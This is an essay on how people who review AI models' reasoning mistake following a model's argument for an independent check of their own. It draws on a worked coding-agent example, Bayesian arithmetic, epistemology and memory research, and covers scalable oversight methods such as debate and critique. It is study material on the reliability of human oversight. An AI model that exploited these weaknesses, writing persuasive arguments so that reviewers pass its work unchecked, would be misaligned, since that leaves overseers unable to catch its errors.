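# When human reviewers mistake a model's argument for their own check

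## What it means to check a model's reasoning for oneself

People who supervise AI systems often have to decide whether a model's answer is right, and one ordinary way is to read the reasoning the model gives for it. These reviewers may test the claims in the reasoning, or they may just follow it to the end and find that they agree. Some who only follow it may come away believing that they verified the answer independently. This mistake is a kind of what psychologists call source confusion, in which a person assigns a thought or an action to the wrong source.

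An invented but everyday case shows how this could happen. A coding agent, which is a model that edits programs and runs commands on its own, proposes a change to a website. The website keeps a table of logins and deletes the expired ones whenever anybody loads a page. The agent proposes to delete them once an hour instead, and attaches a ten-step argument that this is safe:

1. Each login is a row in the table, with the time at which it expires.
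2. At present the program deletes expired rows on every page load.
3. These deletions slow the database at busy hours.
4. The change moves them to a job that runs once an hour.
5. An expired row may therefore stay in the table for up to an hour.
6. Only one function reads the table to decide whether a visitor is logged in.
7. That function compares the expiry time with the clock before it accepts a row.
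8. It will therefore reject an expired row that is still in the table.
9. The agent's tests for this change all pass.
10. So nobody can use an expired login, and the change is safe.

The reviewer reads each step, sees how it fits with the earlier ones, finds nothing to object to, and approves the change with the note "I verified this". But step 6 is false. An older function, which serves the phone app, also reads the table and accepts any row it finds there, so an expired login now keeps working on phones for up to an hour. Searching the program for the table's name would have found the older function in seconds, but the reviewer accepted step 6 because it sounded plausible, without running the search.

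Companies now rely heavily on reports of this kind. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, cites the stock-market filing of Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory. According to the filing, its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and its engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing code line by line. Montoro adds that Anthropic does not define a contribution or say how much of the code goes into use without human changes, so the figure does not show how closely anyone reviewed it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

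Developers elsewhere report the same difficulty. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) expects that teams with more changes than they can thoughtfully evaluate will either add an automated first pass or accept that "human review becomes performative". Performative review does limited harm when everybody recognises it as such, but a reviewer who sincerely believes they have checked the code is harder to correct.

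### The definition

An *independent check* is a test of a claim that could show the model is wrong, regardless of what the model argued. Searching the program for the table's name is an independent check of step 6 because the search will find the phone app's function if it exists, however long or persuasive step 6 is.

A *dependent check* is a review in which the reviewer passes the model's reasoning because the model's own argument persuaded them. Reading step 6 and finding it reasonable is a dependent check. The step was false, but the reviewer passed it just as they would have if it had been true.

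How much effort a reviewer makes doesn't determine whether their check is independent of the model's argument. Someone may read step 6 four times, slowly and suspiciously, and still depend on the argument, because rereading it won't reveal a function it leaves out. Even a lazy five-second search is independent, because it could find that function. An independent reviewer can still use the model's argument, and usually has to take the claim from it to know what to test.

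Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a related criterion for work that people delegate to AI agents. Every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that a third party can test it. Without such a condition, Lumbroso argues, an outsider cannot tell the decision from a rubber stamp. The paper is conceptual and most of its illustrations come from Lumbroso's own projects, but the criterion also applies well to reviewers. A reviewer who ran the search can say that a second function would have made them refuse the change. Someone who only read the argument could say the same, and Lumbroso concedes that people and models can make such conditions up, but once the condition is stated, somebody else can run the search to check whether it holds.

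*Source monitoring* is the mental process of judging where a memory, thought or belief came from. When it goes wrong, the result is *source confusion*. In review, this means the reviewer mistakes the model's argument for their own check.

- The reviewer's verdict depended on the model's argument.
- The reviewer believes that it did not.

Both conditions apply to each claim separately. Suppose the reviewer opened the function in step 7 and saw the comparison with the clock, but accepted step 6 as written. "I verified this" is then true of step 7 but false of step 6, and also false of step 10, which depends on both. People seldom report their work in that much detail, and a reviewer who has checked part of an argument can easily come to think they have checked all of it.

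The second condition concerns what the reviewer believes, so loose wording alone does not meet it. Some reviewers say "verified" when they mean that they read something and saw no problem. They have reported badly, but they know they only read it and will say so if a colleague asks.

Reviewers differ in what they count as verifying a change, and their criteria shift when the author is a model. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners what most often makes them decide that they have verified a change enough to approve it. For changes by human authors, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour, and 28.5% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases. For changes by AI, more chose their own reasoning (55.2%) than tests (23.8%). Other answers also suggested caution about AI. Just over half said they sometimes verify difficult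 logic by trusting a human author's reasoning, while 15.0% said they trust AI output if the tests pass.

Reasoning through critical cases looks like a healthy reaction to code that arrives with machine-written tests. But a reviewer who draws up the cases alone and one who goes through the cases in the model's argument could both sincerely choose that answer, because the two kinds of check can feel much alike. Any survey about checking has this limit, since reviewers who are wrong about how they checked will report what they believe.

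### Errors that look similar

Several familiar failures of review can each lead to the same bad approval, even when the reviewer is not mistaken about where the verdict came from.

*Knowing deference* meets the first condition and fails the second. The reviewer accepts step 6 because the agent is usually right about such things, and would give that reason if asked. This may be a sensible use of time, and a colleague who hears the reason knows that nobody has looked for other functions yet. Developers report a good deal of deference that they are aware of. In a survey reported by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 64 of them also said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a privileged command or reading a file of secrets, without close review.

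*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and pay too little attention to evidence against it. For example, a reviewer might skim past a warning in the server's log about expired logins from phones because the agent has called the change safe. If asked afterwards, the reviewer might well say that they trusted the tool. Automation bias can lead to source confusion if the reviewer later remembers having read the log carefully, but it can also occur without source confusion.

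*Confirmation bias* can occur without a model. A reviewer who has long wanted an hourly job looks for evidence that hourly jobs work well, finds plenty, and stops. The search was one-sided, but the reviewer is right to consider it their own.

A reviewer may also *simply fail to spot a flaw*. For example, the reviewer searches for the table's name and misses the older function because it refers to the table by an abbreviation. This check was weak but independent, so the reviewer's report, "I checked for other functions," is true.

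Experiments on reviewers tend to record the last of these failures, and their results are easy to overinterpret. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with a model-written assertion, a line of code that states what should be true of the function's result and raises an error if it is not. The programmers had to decide whether each assertion was correct. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Plain-language explanations brought no overall benefit, and poor ones left the programmers more confident than no explanation did (4.25 against 3.99).

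So the programmers often missed errors and felt sure anyway. But Kaufman and Murali asked them how confident they were, not where their verdicts had come from, and a person can be overconfident in a judgment that is their own. To observe the error defined above, an experimenter would have to establish what a verdict depended on and also ask the reviewer where it came from. No known experiment does both with people who review AI reasoning.

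### Hard cases

Suppose a mathematician goes through a model's proof line by line, looking for errors. They redo the algebra, try to find a number that makes the inequality fail, and check whether the cited theorem applies. This check is independent even though the model chose every line and their order, because the mathematician might have found an error with any of these tests.

Another reader may spend the same hour on the same lines and only follow them. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, recalls that students routinely learn to state the formal definition of a limit without being able to decide whether a given function satisfies it. Similarly, a reader who has only followed a proof may be unable to say what would have made line four fail, which is a useful question to ask. Osano also argues that the same step-by-step explanation that helps people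 learn when it is correct makes an error persuasive when it is not. According to Osano, some verification takes little effort and is limited in scope, while some takes nearly the competence needed to construct the work. In the second case, following the work is easier than testing it, and the reader may be unable to test it at all.

If every line of a proof is valid and the last line is the theorem, nothing the proof leaves out can make the theorem false. Most arguments, including the one about logins, lack this advantage. Step 10 moves from "nobody can use an expired login" to "the change is safe", but a change can be unsafe in ways that no step mentions. For example, the hourly job might fail over a weekend and let the table fill the disk. A reviewer could properly test all ten steps and still depend on the model to choose which risks to consider.

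**Researching only the questions the model suggested.** Suppose the agent ends by recommending that the reviewer check whether the server's clock is accurate and whether two copies of the hourly job can run at once. The reviewer investigates both properly, and either test could have shown that the model was wrong. The reviewer has independently checked the claims about the clock and the job, but not the claim that the change is safe, because they relied on the model's list of dangers, which left out the phone app. It would be accurate for them to say "I checked the clock and the job", but "I looked into the risks" would be a case of source confusion if they have come to think of the list as their own.

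Reviewers may let the model's argument determine what they check first. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes earlier observations of 22 professional analysts verifying AI-generated data analyses. The analysts began by asking what the tool had done, and turned to whether the result made sense when something looked off. Code review is a different task, but if code reviewers work in the same order, they may never look beyond an argument in which nothing looks off.

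**Recalling an objection that the model already raised.** Over lunch, the reviewer wonders whether someone could use an expired login during the hour before the job runs. They then work out that the function prevents this by comparing the expiry time with the clock. Step 5 of the agent's argument raised this problem and steps 6 to 8 solved it, but the reviewer feels that they found and solved it themselves. The agent may not have intended this effect, since any argument that deals with an objection has to mention it.

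The reviewer's objection is a fair example of what psychologists call *cryptomnesia*, taking someone else's idea for one's own without knowing it. Whether this matters depends on what the reviewer does next. If they try to use an expired login, from a browser and then from a phone, the borrowed question has led to a useful, independent test. If they settle the objection with the answer from steps 6 to 8, both conditions hold, and they have mistaken the model's argument for their own check. That mistake may be especially convincing because the reviewer remembers having doubted.

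The reviewer reruns the agent's tests, and they all pass. This is an independent check of step 9, because the tests could have failed. It is a much weaker check of step 10, because the agent chose what to test and nobody wrote a test for the phone app.

Kaufman and Murali give an example of a test that can pass wrong code and reject correct code. A function is meant to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. A model writes an assertion to test it: if the function answers yes, then some two *unequal* numbers in the list must be closer than the threshold. The assertion checks nothing when the function answers no, so a function that always answers no passes every time. For a list containing only two 2s, the right answer is yes, but that answer makes the assertion raise an error. A reviewer who reruns this test learns whether the function agrees with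 the model's interpretation of the task, including its mistakes. Some practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues reject such evidence. "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code," one wrote.

### At the moment of judgment and afterwards

Suppose someone finds the fault in the phone app three weeks later, and an auditor asks the reviewer whether they made sure that nothing else read the table. The reviewer says, "Yes, I looked." This answer could be sincere but false for two reasons. Reading step 6 may have felt like looking, so the reviewer already believed they had checked when they approved. Or they may have known then that they were taking step 6 on trust, but three weeks later still believed that nothing else read the table and had forgotten how they came to believe it.

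A reviewer who mistakes a model's argument for their own check while still deciding may reach a different decision, because they see little reason to keep checking. If the confusion sets in later, it leaves the decision unchanged but makes the statement, audit or incident report that other people rely on inaccurate. A team that learns from such reports will conclude that its search for other functions failed, when nobody searched.

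Most research on memory for sources bears on the later kind. In a typical experiment, people see, hear or do something, and after a delay they say where it came from. The results apply fairly directly to an audit, but applying them to a reviewer who presses "approve" with the argument still on the screen takes a further step, which has less evidence behind it.

Written records could settle some of these cases, but only 41 of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit what their agents do. Even a log of the agent's actions would not show whether the reviewer ran a search, and an auditor often has to rely on the reviewer's memory for that.

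### Oversight methods that rely on a human judge

Researchers have proposed several ways of using models to help people review other models. In several of these, a person reads a model's argument and must then decide. They are forms of *scalable oversight*, methods that let weaker judges, such as people, supervise models more capable than themselves. Researchers hope that a model's help will make up for what the judge could not work out alone.

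In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides before the reviewer, who is called the judge. One model would defend the change to the login table, and the other would look for anything that could make it fail, including the phone app. The judge reads both arguments and picks a winner.

In *critique*, a model points out flaws in an answer to help the reviewer. A good critique of the ten-step argument would name the older function and explain that step 6 is false. The reviewer could then read the function to check, or simply believe the critique.

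In *consultancy*, a single model argues to a judge for one answer. Researchers use it mainly as a comparison for debate. The experimenter may assign the answer, or the model may choose it, which is called open consultancy. The reviewer of the login change is in much the same position as a judge in open consultancy, since the reviewer has one agent's case for its own work and no opposing case.

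## What a check adds when it is not independent

A reviewer's approval is evidence for an answer only if the reviewer would have been less likely to approve it had it been wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

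odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right answers that pass ÷ share of wrong answers that pass)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If a reviewer passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, the ratio is 1, and their approval doesn't change the probability that an answer is right.

If a model is right 75% of the time, the odds that any given answer is right start at 3 to 1. An independent check that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, so a pass raises the odds to 13.5 to 1, or a 93.1% chance that the answer is right. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 are right and 250 are wrong. The check passes 675 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones, so 6.9% of the approved answers are wrong. These numbers, and the others worked out below, are illustrative figures, not measurements of how often people accept wrong answers.

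### When the reviewer only follows some of the arguments

Now suppose that on 60% of the items the reviewer makes a dependent check, in which they only follow the model's argument and always pass it. This happens equally often with right and wrong answers. On the other 40%, they check as before.

| Items | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
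| 600 followed | 450 | 150 | 75.0% |
| 400 checked | 270 | 20 | 93.1% |
| All 1,000 | 720 | 170 | 80.9% |

Approval now raises confidence in an answer only from 75% to 80.9%, and the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 6.9% to 19.1%. The reviewer is as good at checking as before but does less of it. They also approve 890 answers instead of 725, so a manager who judged the model by its approval rate would think it had improved.

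Approving every answer is the extreme case for a reviewer who only follows the model's argument. Most people would object to an argument that contradicted itself. If such a reviewer passed 95% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, a pass would raise confidence in an answer from 75% to 79.2%. That small gain depends on the wrong answers coming with worse arguments, and it disappears if the model argues equally well for right and wrong answers.

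### What confusion adds to dependence

A reviewer who knows which answers they approved only by following the model's argument can tell their colleagues. The colleagues then have 600 such answers, of which 75% are correct, and 290 others, of which 93.1% are correct. If they have time to recheck 600 answers, they will pick the first group. An independent check with the same pass rates catches 120 of the 150 errors in that group, which leaves 50 wrong answers among all those still approved.

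If the reviewer mistakes the model's arguments for their own checks, they will sincerely report "I verified this" for all 890 approvals, even though 170 of the approved answers are wrong. Colleagues who recheck 600 at random will come across about 115 of the wrong answers and catch about 92 at best, leaving 78. But they may see no reason to recheck any. If they take the reports at face value, they will give each answer a 93.1% chance of being correct and expect only about 61 errors among the 890.

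An audit could correct part of this. If it showed that this reviewer follows 60% of arguments, someone could lower the figure for every approval to 80.9%, which would be right on average, but they still couldn't tell which answers the reviewer had checked and which he or she had approved by following the argument.

In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett gives an example that shows why each item needs its own label. Beth writes her confidence beside each answer in a logic exam, and Chad can see her paper. When Beth is 90% confident, the highest she ever goes, he copies her answer. Otherwise he works the problem out himself. Chad's agreement adds evidence only on the problems he worked out himself, so Barnett concludes that we should assess opinions for dependence, not the people who hold them. Similarly, a reviewer's honest statement that they "usually check" doesn't show whether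 they checked a particular item.

### Adding a second reviewer

Requiring a second approval can add little when the same arguments persuade both reviewers. Suppose the second reviewer has the same habits as the first and follows the arguments on the same 600 items, which is plausible if the same passages persuade them both. Both reviewers pass all 600. They check the other 400 separately, and both pass 243 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Of the 847 answers that both approve, 693 are right, or 81.8%, which is less than one percentage point higher than with one approval.

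Someone who took both approvals for independent checks would multiply the odds by 4.5 twice and conclude that a doubly approved answer has a 98.4% chance of being correct. They would expect 1.6% of these answers to be wrong, but the true share is 18.2%, about eleven times as high. Most of the gap comes from counting items as checked when the reviewer only followed the model's argument. Suppose each reviewer still followed 60% of the arguments, but which ones they followed was unrelated to the other reviewer's choices. A doubly approved answer would then still have only an 85.7% chance of being correct.

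Requiring more such reviewers to approve an answer makes their approval slightly less reliable. When ten all approve, the answer is right 78.7% of the time, which is less than when one does. Unanimous approval is a sign that nobody checked, because all ten are certain to agree when they merely follow the model's argument, while ten real checks of a right answer all pass only about a third of the time.

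Voting by majority avoids that particular trap, and it is the case that the Condorcet jury theorem covers. The theorem goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently of each other, then a majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are, and approaches certainty as the number grows. Here is how often a majority would correctly judge the 1,000 answers:

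| Number of reviewers | All check every item | All follow the same 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 83.1% |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 85% |

The right-hand column stops at 85% because 150 wrong answers sit among the followed items, and every additional reviewer passes them too.

In the theorem, independence means that once we fix whether the answer is right, learning one reviewer's verdict does not change the chance of another's. Without fixing that, we can still learn something about one verdict from the other. As Barnett points out, two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time because they are both good. Our reviewers violate the condition because if one has passed a wrong answer, it was probably a followed item, so the other has probably passed it too.

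They also fail the competence requirement, since each passes 68% of wrong answers. Reducing the share of followed items to 30% isolates the effect of dependence, because each reviewer then rejects 56% of wrong answers, which is enough for the theorem. A large group would then reject nearly 100% of wrong answers if its members followed different arguments at random, but at most 92.5% if they all followed the same ones.

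### Goldman's argument about followers

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) reached the general form of this result in *Experts* while studying a different problem, how laypeople should choose between experts who disagree. In one section, he asks whether they should side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and asks whether the followers' agreement should count for anything more once a layperson has taken the guru's opinion into account.

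Call the guru X, a follower Y, and the claim H. The likelihood ratio for "X and Y both believe H" is the ratio for X alone multiplied by a second fraction:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so both probabilities are 1, the fraction is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence to X's. The fraction is still 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

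With the model as X and the reviewer as Y, this fraction is the likelihood ratio of the review, which is 4.5 on items the reviewer checked and 1 on those where the reviewer followed the model's argument. The fraction also shows why a record of rejections proves little. Barnett describes a version of Chad who rolls a die before each question. He copies Beth's answer unless the die comes up six, in which case he writes the opposite. He disagrees with her fairly often and is right more often than not, but someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from his only whether the die came up six. A reviewer who rejected one answer in six at random to look critical would add no more information about which answers are right.

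For Y's agreement with X to count as evidence, the layperson needs reason to think that Y would sometimes have recognised a falsehood that X believed. Goldman describes two ways this could happen. Y may have reached the belief independently of X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, thought of possible objections that X never considered, and found that they fail. A reviewer who starts from the model's argument can therefore still add evidence, if some of the reviewer's objections are new and could have succeeded.

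### Coady's and Lackey's replies

Two philosophers have argued that agreement from followers can be stronger evidence than this. David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2007), argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt illustrate the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with people who repeat a weather forecast. These people may be poor meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists, in which case their agreement is evidence that the forecaster is worth hearing. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, finds the point persuasive and applies it to climate science, where most researchers may take a given result from a few colleagues but know well which colleagues to trust.

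For example, a visitor to a town thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. A local forecaster, who is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time), predicts rain, and the visitor's confidence in rain rises to 70%. A resident then repeats the forecast. If residents believe good forecasters 80% of the time and useless ones 20% of the time, the visitor should now be 82% confident of rain, even though the resident never looked at the sky.

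Coady is right about this case, but it depends on the visitor not knowing how good the forecaster was. In the review example, everybody already knows that the model is right 75% of the time, and the calculation uses that figure. A reviewer who approves an answer out of general trust in the model therefore adds no information. The approval would add information if the reviewer knew which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong and approved only answers to the other kinds. Coady also defends going by the numbers only with qualifications, and grants that Goldman's principle points towards an important truth about information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices instead of using what they know themselves.

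In her 2013 reply, Jennifer Lackey argues that whether a follower's agreement adds support depends on how they rely on the source. She agrees with Goldman that someone who merely parrots a source adds nothing. But some people rely on a source *autonomously*: they assess its reliability, watch for evidence against what it tells them, and compare that with their other beliefs. Lackey holds that their agreement adds support even when their belief rests completely on the source. Alves and Posselt illustrate this with a food analyst who did not test a pizza for gluten herself, but heard two colleagues report opposite results and sided with the one she knew and trusted. Her training would have stopped her from accepting a result that made no sense.

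The reply matters for reviewers because many of them do read in this autonomous way. An engineer who has worked on a program for years may follow the model's argument about it and run no test, yet would have stopped at a step that clashed with what they remember. This adds some support, and how much depends on how often they would have stopped. Here Barnett improves on Lackey. On Barnett's account, the value of a second opinion depends on how well an outsider who knew the first could have predicted it. If Chad double-checks every answer he copies from Beth but never changes one, his agreement is worthless, however conscientious he is. Suppose instead that Beth is right five times in six, and that Chad has an even chance of catching a mistake and never spoils a correct answer. Their agreement would then raise confidence from 83% to 91%. Agreement between two fully independent solvers of Beth's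 ability would raise it to 96%.

Barnett also separates trust in a source from agreement with it. Chad may look into Beth's record, find it excellent, and then copy her answer. His favourable assessment is evidence for her answer, but his copying adds nothing to that evidence, which would be equally good if he fell ill and missed the exam.

One of Barnett's cases closely resembles a review. Beth has an argument, and Chad finds it convincing. How much his agreement supports her argument depends on how likely he was to be persuaded if it was good and how likely if it was bad. These are the two pass rates in the formula at the start, and they would also determine how much weight a judge's verdict in a debate deserves. A reviewer can't estimate either rate from the feeling of having been convinced, because good and bad arguments can both produce it.

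People's judgments can be dependent even if they never meet or read the same argument. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex by the same visual rule, which is 90% reliable and which they never misapply. When they all call a chicken male, the chance that they are right is 90%, the same as for one person alone. Similarly, two reviewers who run the same search on a program will both miss whatever that search misses. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that when companies use AI to verify AI, the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, in which case its approval creates false confidence.

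Dependence can also help. If two people are good at different things and so seldom make the same mistake, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two equally reliable people whose errors are independent. In Barnett's limiting case, two people are each right five times in six and never wrong together, so whatever they agree on is certain. For the login change in the earlier example, a second reviewer who knew the phone app would therefore have been more useful than another expert on the website.

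## How people tell their own mental work from another's

Colleagues can allow for a check that depended on the model's argument only if the reviewer can say which answers they tested and which they approved by following the argument. Psychologists have studied this kind of ability since the early 1980s, using word lists, puzzles and simple actions such as shaking a bottle. The experiments show what people use to decide that a piece of work was their own, although the participants weren't reviewing AI reasoning.

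### Inferring the source of a memory

In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published an account of how people tell things they perceived from things they only imagined. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's *Source Monitoring* (1993) set out a more general framework that also covers eyewitness testimony, fiction mistaken for fact, and cryptomnesia. Its main claim is that memories carry no reliable label for where they came from, so people have to infer the source, usually quickly and without deliberation.

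According to Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, people judge where a memory came from by comparing the details they recall with what they expect of memories from different sources. These details can include what they saw and heard, where and when the event happened, how they felt, and what they were thinking. Memories of things people saw usually contain more visual and spatial detail than memories of things they imagined, which contain more traces of deliberate mental work, such as the effort of forming an image. So people tend to take a vivid memory for something they saw, and a memory full of thinking for something they produced. This can mislead them, because some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

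People judge more slowly when a mistake would be serious, looking for further memories and reasoning about whether their first impression can be right. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, somebody vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, and then recalls that Frank was out of town at the time.

People also judge where a memory came from by what is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* explains that someone may decide they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, even if they don't remember reading it there. A conscientious engineer could similarly conclude that they looked for other code that reads a table because they always do. This inference is usually right for people with good habits, but it is wrong when they skip the check.

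People mistake the source of a memory more often when they were distracted during the event, when two sources resemble each other, or when they judge hastily or by a low standard. They also need less information to recognise a claim than to name its source, as Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) note in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*. A reviewer can therefore be sure that they have met a claim before without knowing whether they found it themselves or read it.

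### What hard reading leaves behind

Suppose the reviewer of the login change works hard at steps 6 to 8. They picture an expired row in the table, imagine a visitor trying to use it, and follow the function as it compares the times and turns the visitor away. No experiment has compared this kind of memory with the memory of a real check, but the framework suggests how they would differ:

| Kind of detail | After searching the program | After working through steps 6 to 8 |
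|---|---|---|
| Sights | A typed command and a list of matches | The agent's text and some imagined scenes |
| Time and place | This review, at this desk | The same |
| Feelings | Doubt, then relief or alarm | Doubt, then relief |
| Mental work | Choosing what to search for, reading the matches | Connecting the steps, picturing the case |

The clearest difference between a reviewer's own check and a model's argument is what the reviewer saw on the screen. If they later remember the thinking but not the screen, they have little else to tell the two apart. People recognise their own thinking by the mental work they remember doing, so effort spent following the model's argument should make the two harder to distinguish. A reviewer who only skimmed the argument has less of this work to remember and should find it easier to say that the model did the check.

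This prediction could be wrong because following an argument and devising a test are different kinds of thinking, and people may be able to tell them apart in memory even if both were hard.

Some evidence suggests that people can mistake other kinds of effort for the effort of solving a problem. In *The Eureka Error*, Preston and Wegner (2007) had 26 students take turns with a partner at solving anagrams. Each anagram appeared on both partners' screens for four seconds, followed by the solution. A red dot sometimes appeared to tell the students to squeeze a handgrip. In a surprise test after a five-minute filler task, students claimed to have solved 10.5% of their partner's anagrams when they had squeezed during the problem and relaxed as the solution appeared. With other patterns of squeezing, they claimed between 2.8% and 6.2%. A second experiment, with 51 students, used hard-to-read type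 instead of the handgrip. Students claimed 8.8% of their partner's anagrams when the problem was hard to read and the solution was easy to read, and about 6% otherwise.

Preston and Wegner deny that source confusion, which they define as the students being too distracted to notice who had solved what, explains these results. Distraction should have had the largest effect when the effort coincided with the solution, and it didn't. But their own explanation, that people treat a rise and fall in effort as a sign that they had the idea, relies on a cue that is part of Johnson's framework. Following a difficult argument involves a similar rise and fall, with strain while a step is unclear and relief when it makes sense. Even when the effect was strongest, though, students claimed only about one in ten of their partner's solutions.

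Relief can also make people think they remember something. In *Discovery Misattribution*, Dougal and Schooler found that people were more likely to say they had studied a word earlier if they had just solved an anagram of it, whether or not they had studied it. When step 8 suddenly makes sense to a reviewer, they might similarly feel that they knew it all along, and so think their own knowledge of the program confirms it.

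Details remembered from real checks could also lead reviewers to believe they made a check that never took place. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin found across three studies that people more often claimed to have seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled one they had really seen. The more objects of that kind they had seen, the more errors they made. If a reviewer opened the function in step 7 and reran the tests in step 9, they will remember code and test results from the same afternoon when they later ask themselves whether they checked step 6.

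### Watching an action and remembering doing it

Some psychologists have studied a more striking error, in which people remember doing something that they only watched. Lindner, Echterhoff and colleagues (2010), in *Observation Inflation*, gave the error its name. They had set out to study imagination and came upon it by accident, according to the Association for Psychological Science, in *False Memories of Self-Performance Result From Watching Others' Actions*. Their experiments had three phases:

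1. Participants received short instructions such as "shake the bottle". They performed some of the actions and only read the others.
2. They watched videos of another person performing some of the actions, including some that they had only read.
3. Two weeks later, in a test they did not expect, they said which actions they had performed in the first phase.

Participants were more likely to falsely remember performing actions they had watched than actions they had not. This happened even when they were warned just before the test, which suggests that telling reviewers about source confusion might not be enough to prevent it. Lindner, Schain and colleagues (2012) repeated the procedure with 58 students in *When Do We Confuse Self and Other in Action Memory?* Students who watched an actor of their own skin colour falsely remembered performing 27% of the actions they had read about and then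 watched, compared with 6% of those they had read about but not watched.

Psychologists disagree about why people sometimes remember performing an action they only watched. Lindner, Echterhoff and colleagues favour *motor simulation*. On this view, watching an action activates some of the same brain processes as performing it, so the memory of watching comes to include traces of movement. *Observation inflation as source confusion* (Neszmélyi and Pfister, 2024) cites supporting experiments in which people made fewer false claims to have performed an action if they made an interfering movement while watching it. If motor simulation is the cause, the effect may not extend to reading an argument, because the reader sees no movement.

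Lange, Hollins and Bach (2017), in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, found no such reduction in errors when people made other movements while watching. Participants took turns with a partner forming letters and shapes with their bodies, and a day later tried to repeat only their own actions. In one experiment, they wrongly repeated an average of 2.63 of the partner's actions after simply watching, and 2.58 after making other movements while watching.

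Another explanation, *shared planning*, is that people who watch a task anticipate the next move much as if they were doing it themselves, and later mistake this anticipation for having done it. The idea comes from studies of children who built toys or completed puzzles with a partner. In *My Command, My Act*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) tested adults who chose which action an experimenter should perform and told her to do it. For actions that participants had otherwise only read, giving the command raised false claims of "I did it" two weeks later by 31.2 percentage points. Merely watching her had an effect of similar size, so people can later claim an action they did not choose.

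The 2012 study provides evidence against the remaining candidate, perceptual similarity, as the main cause. A memory of watching a hand shake a bottle contains much the same sights and sounds as a memory of shaking it, so if this similarity were the main cause, unfamiliar-looking hands should prevent the error. But participants who watched an actor in black gloves still claimed to have performed 24% of the actions they had watched, compared with 8% of those they had not watched.

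Neszmélyi and Pfister think there is substantial evidence that movement plays some role, but that this role could involve either motor simulation or shared planning. If the error requires the sight of a moving body, we can infer little from it about people who read arguments. If anticipation is enough, the error could extend to a reviewer who thinks of step 8 just before reading it.

### Whether careful attention protects people

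Kashihara, Kanayama and colleagues (2017), in *Attentive Observation Is Essential for the Misattribution of Agency to Self-Performance*, found that people were more likely to misremember another person's action as their own when they had watched it attentively. This differs from the usual pattern, in which distraction during an event makes people worse at remembering its source. The researchers showed students videos of a person performing actions in front of a changing background. For some videos, the students concentrated on the action and rated how familiar it was. For others, they counted objects in the background.

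About two weeks later, the 51 students in the analysis falsely claimed to have performed 14% of the actions they had read and then watched attentively. The rate was 4% for those they had watched inattentively, the same as for actions they had not watched at all. Attention clearly increased the error, but the title goes slightly beyond the data, since one statistical test found a small effect even after inattentive watching and another narrowly did not.

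What people attend to seems to matter more than how closely they attend. Kashihara and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the effect disappeared when participants could see the actor's face and concentrated on it. Kashihara and colleagues suggest that looking at the face drew attention away from the action. Another possible explanation is that attending to the face helped people remember who was acting, while attending to the action gave them a richer memory of the action itself.

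Reading an argument carefully is closer to watching the action. The reviewer asks whether step 6 makes sense and how it supports step 8, and has little reason to keep in mind that they have only the agent's word for either step. Careful reading can help the reviewer notice a contradiction or a gap, but it would not necessarily help them remember that they never looked beyond the argument, and might even make them more likely to forget it.

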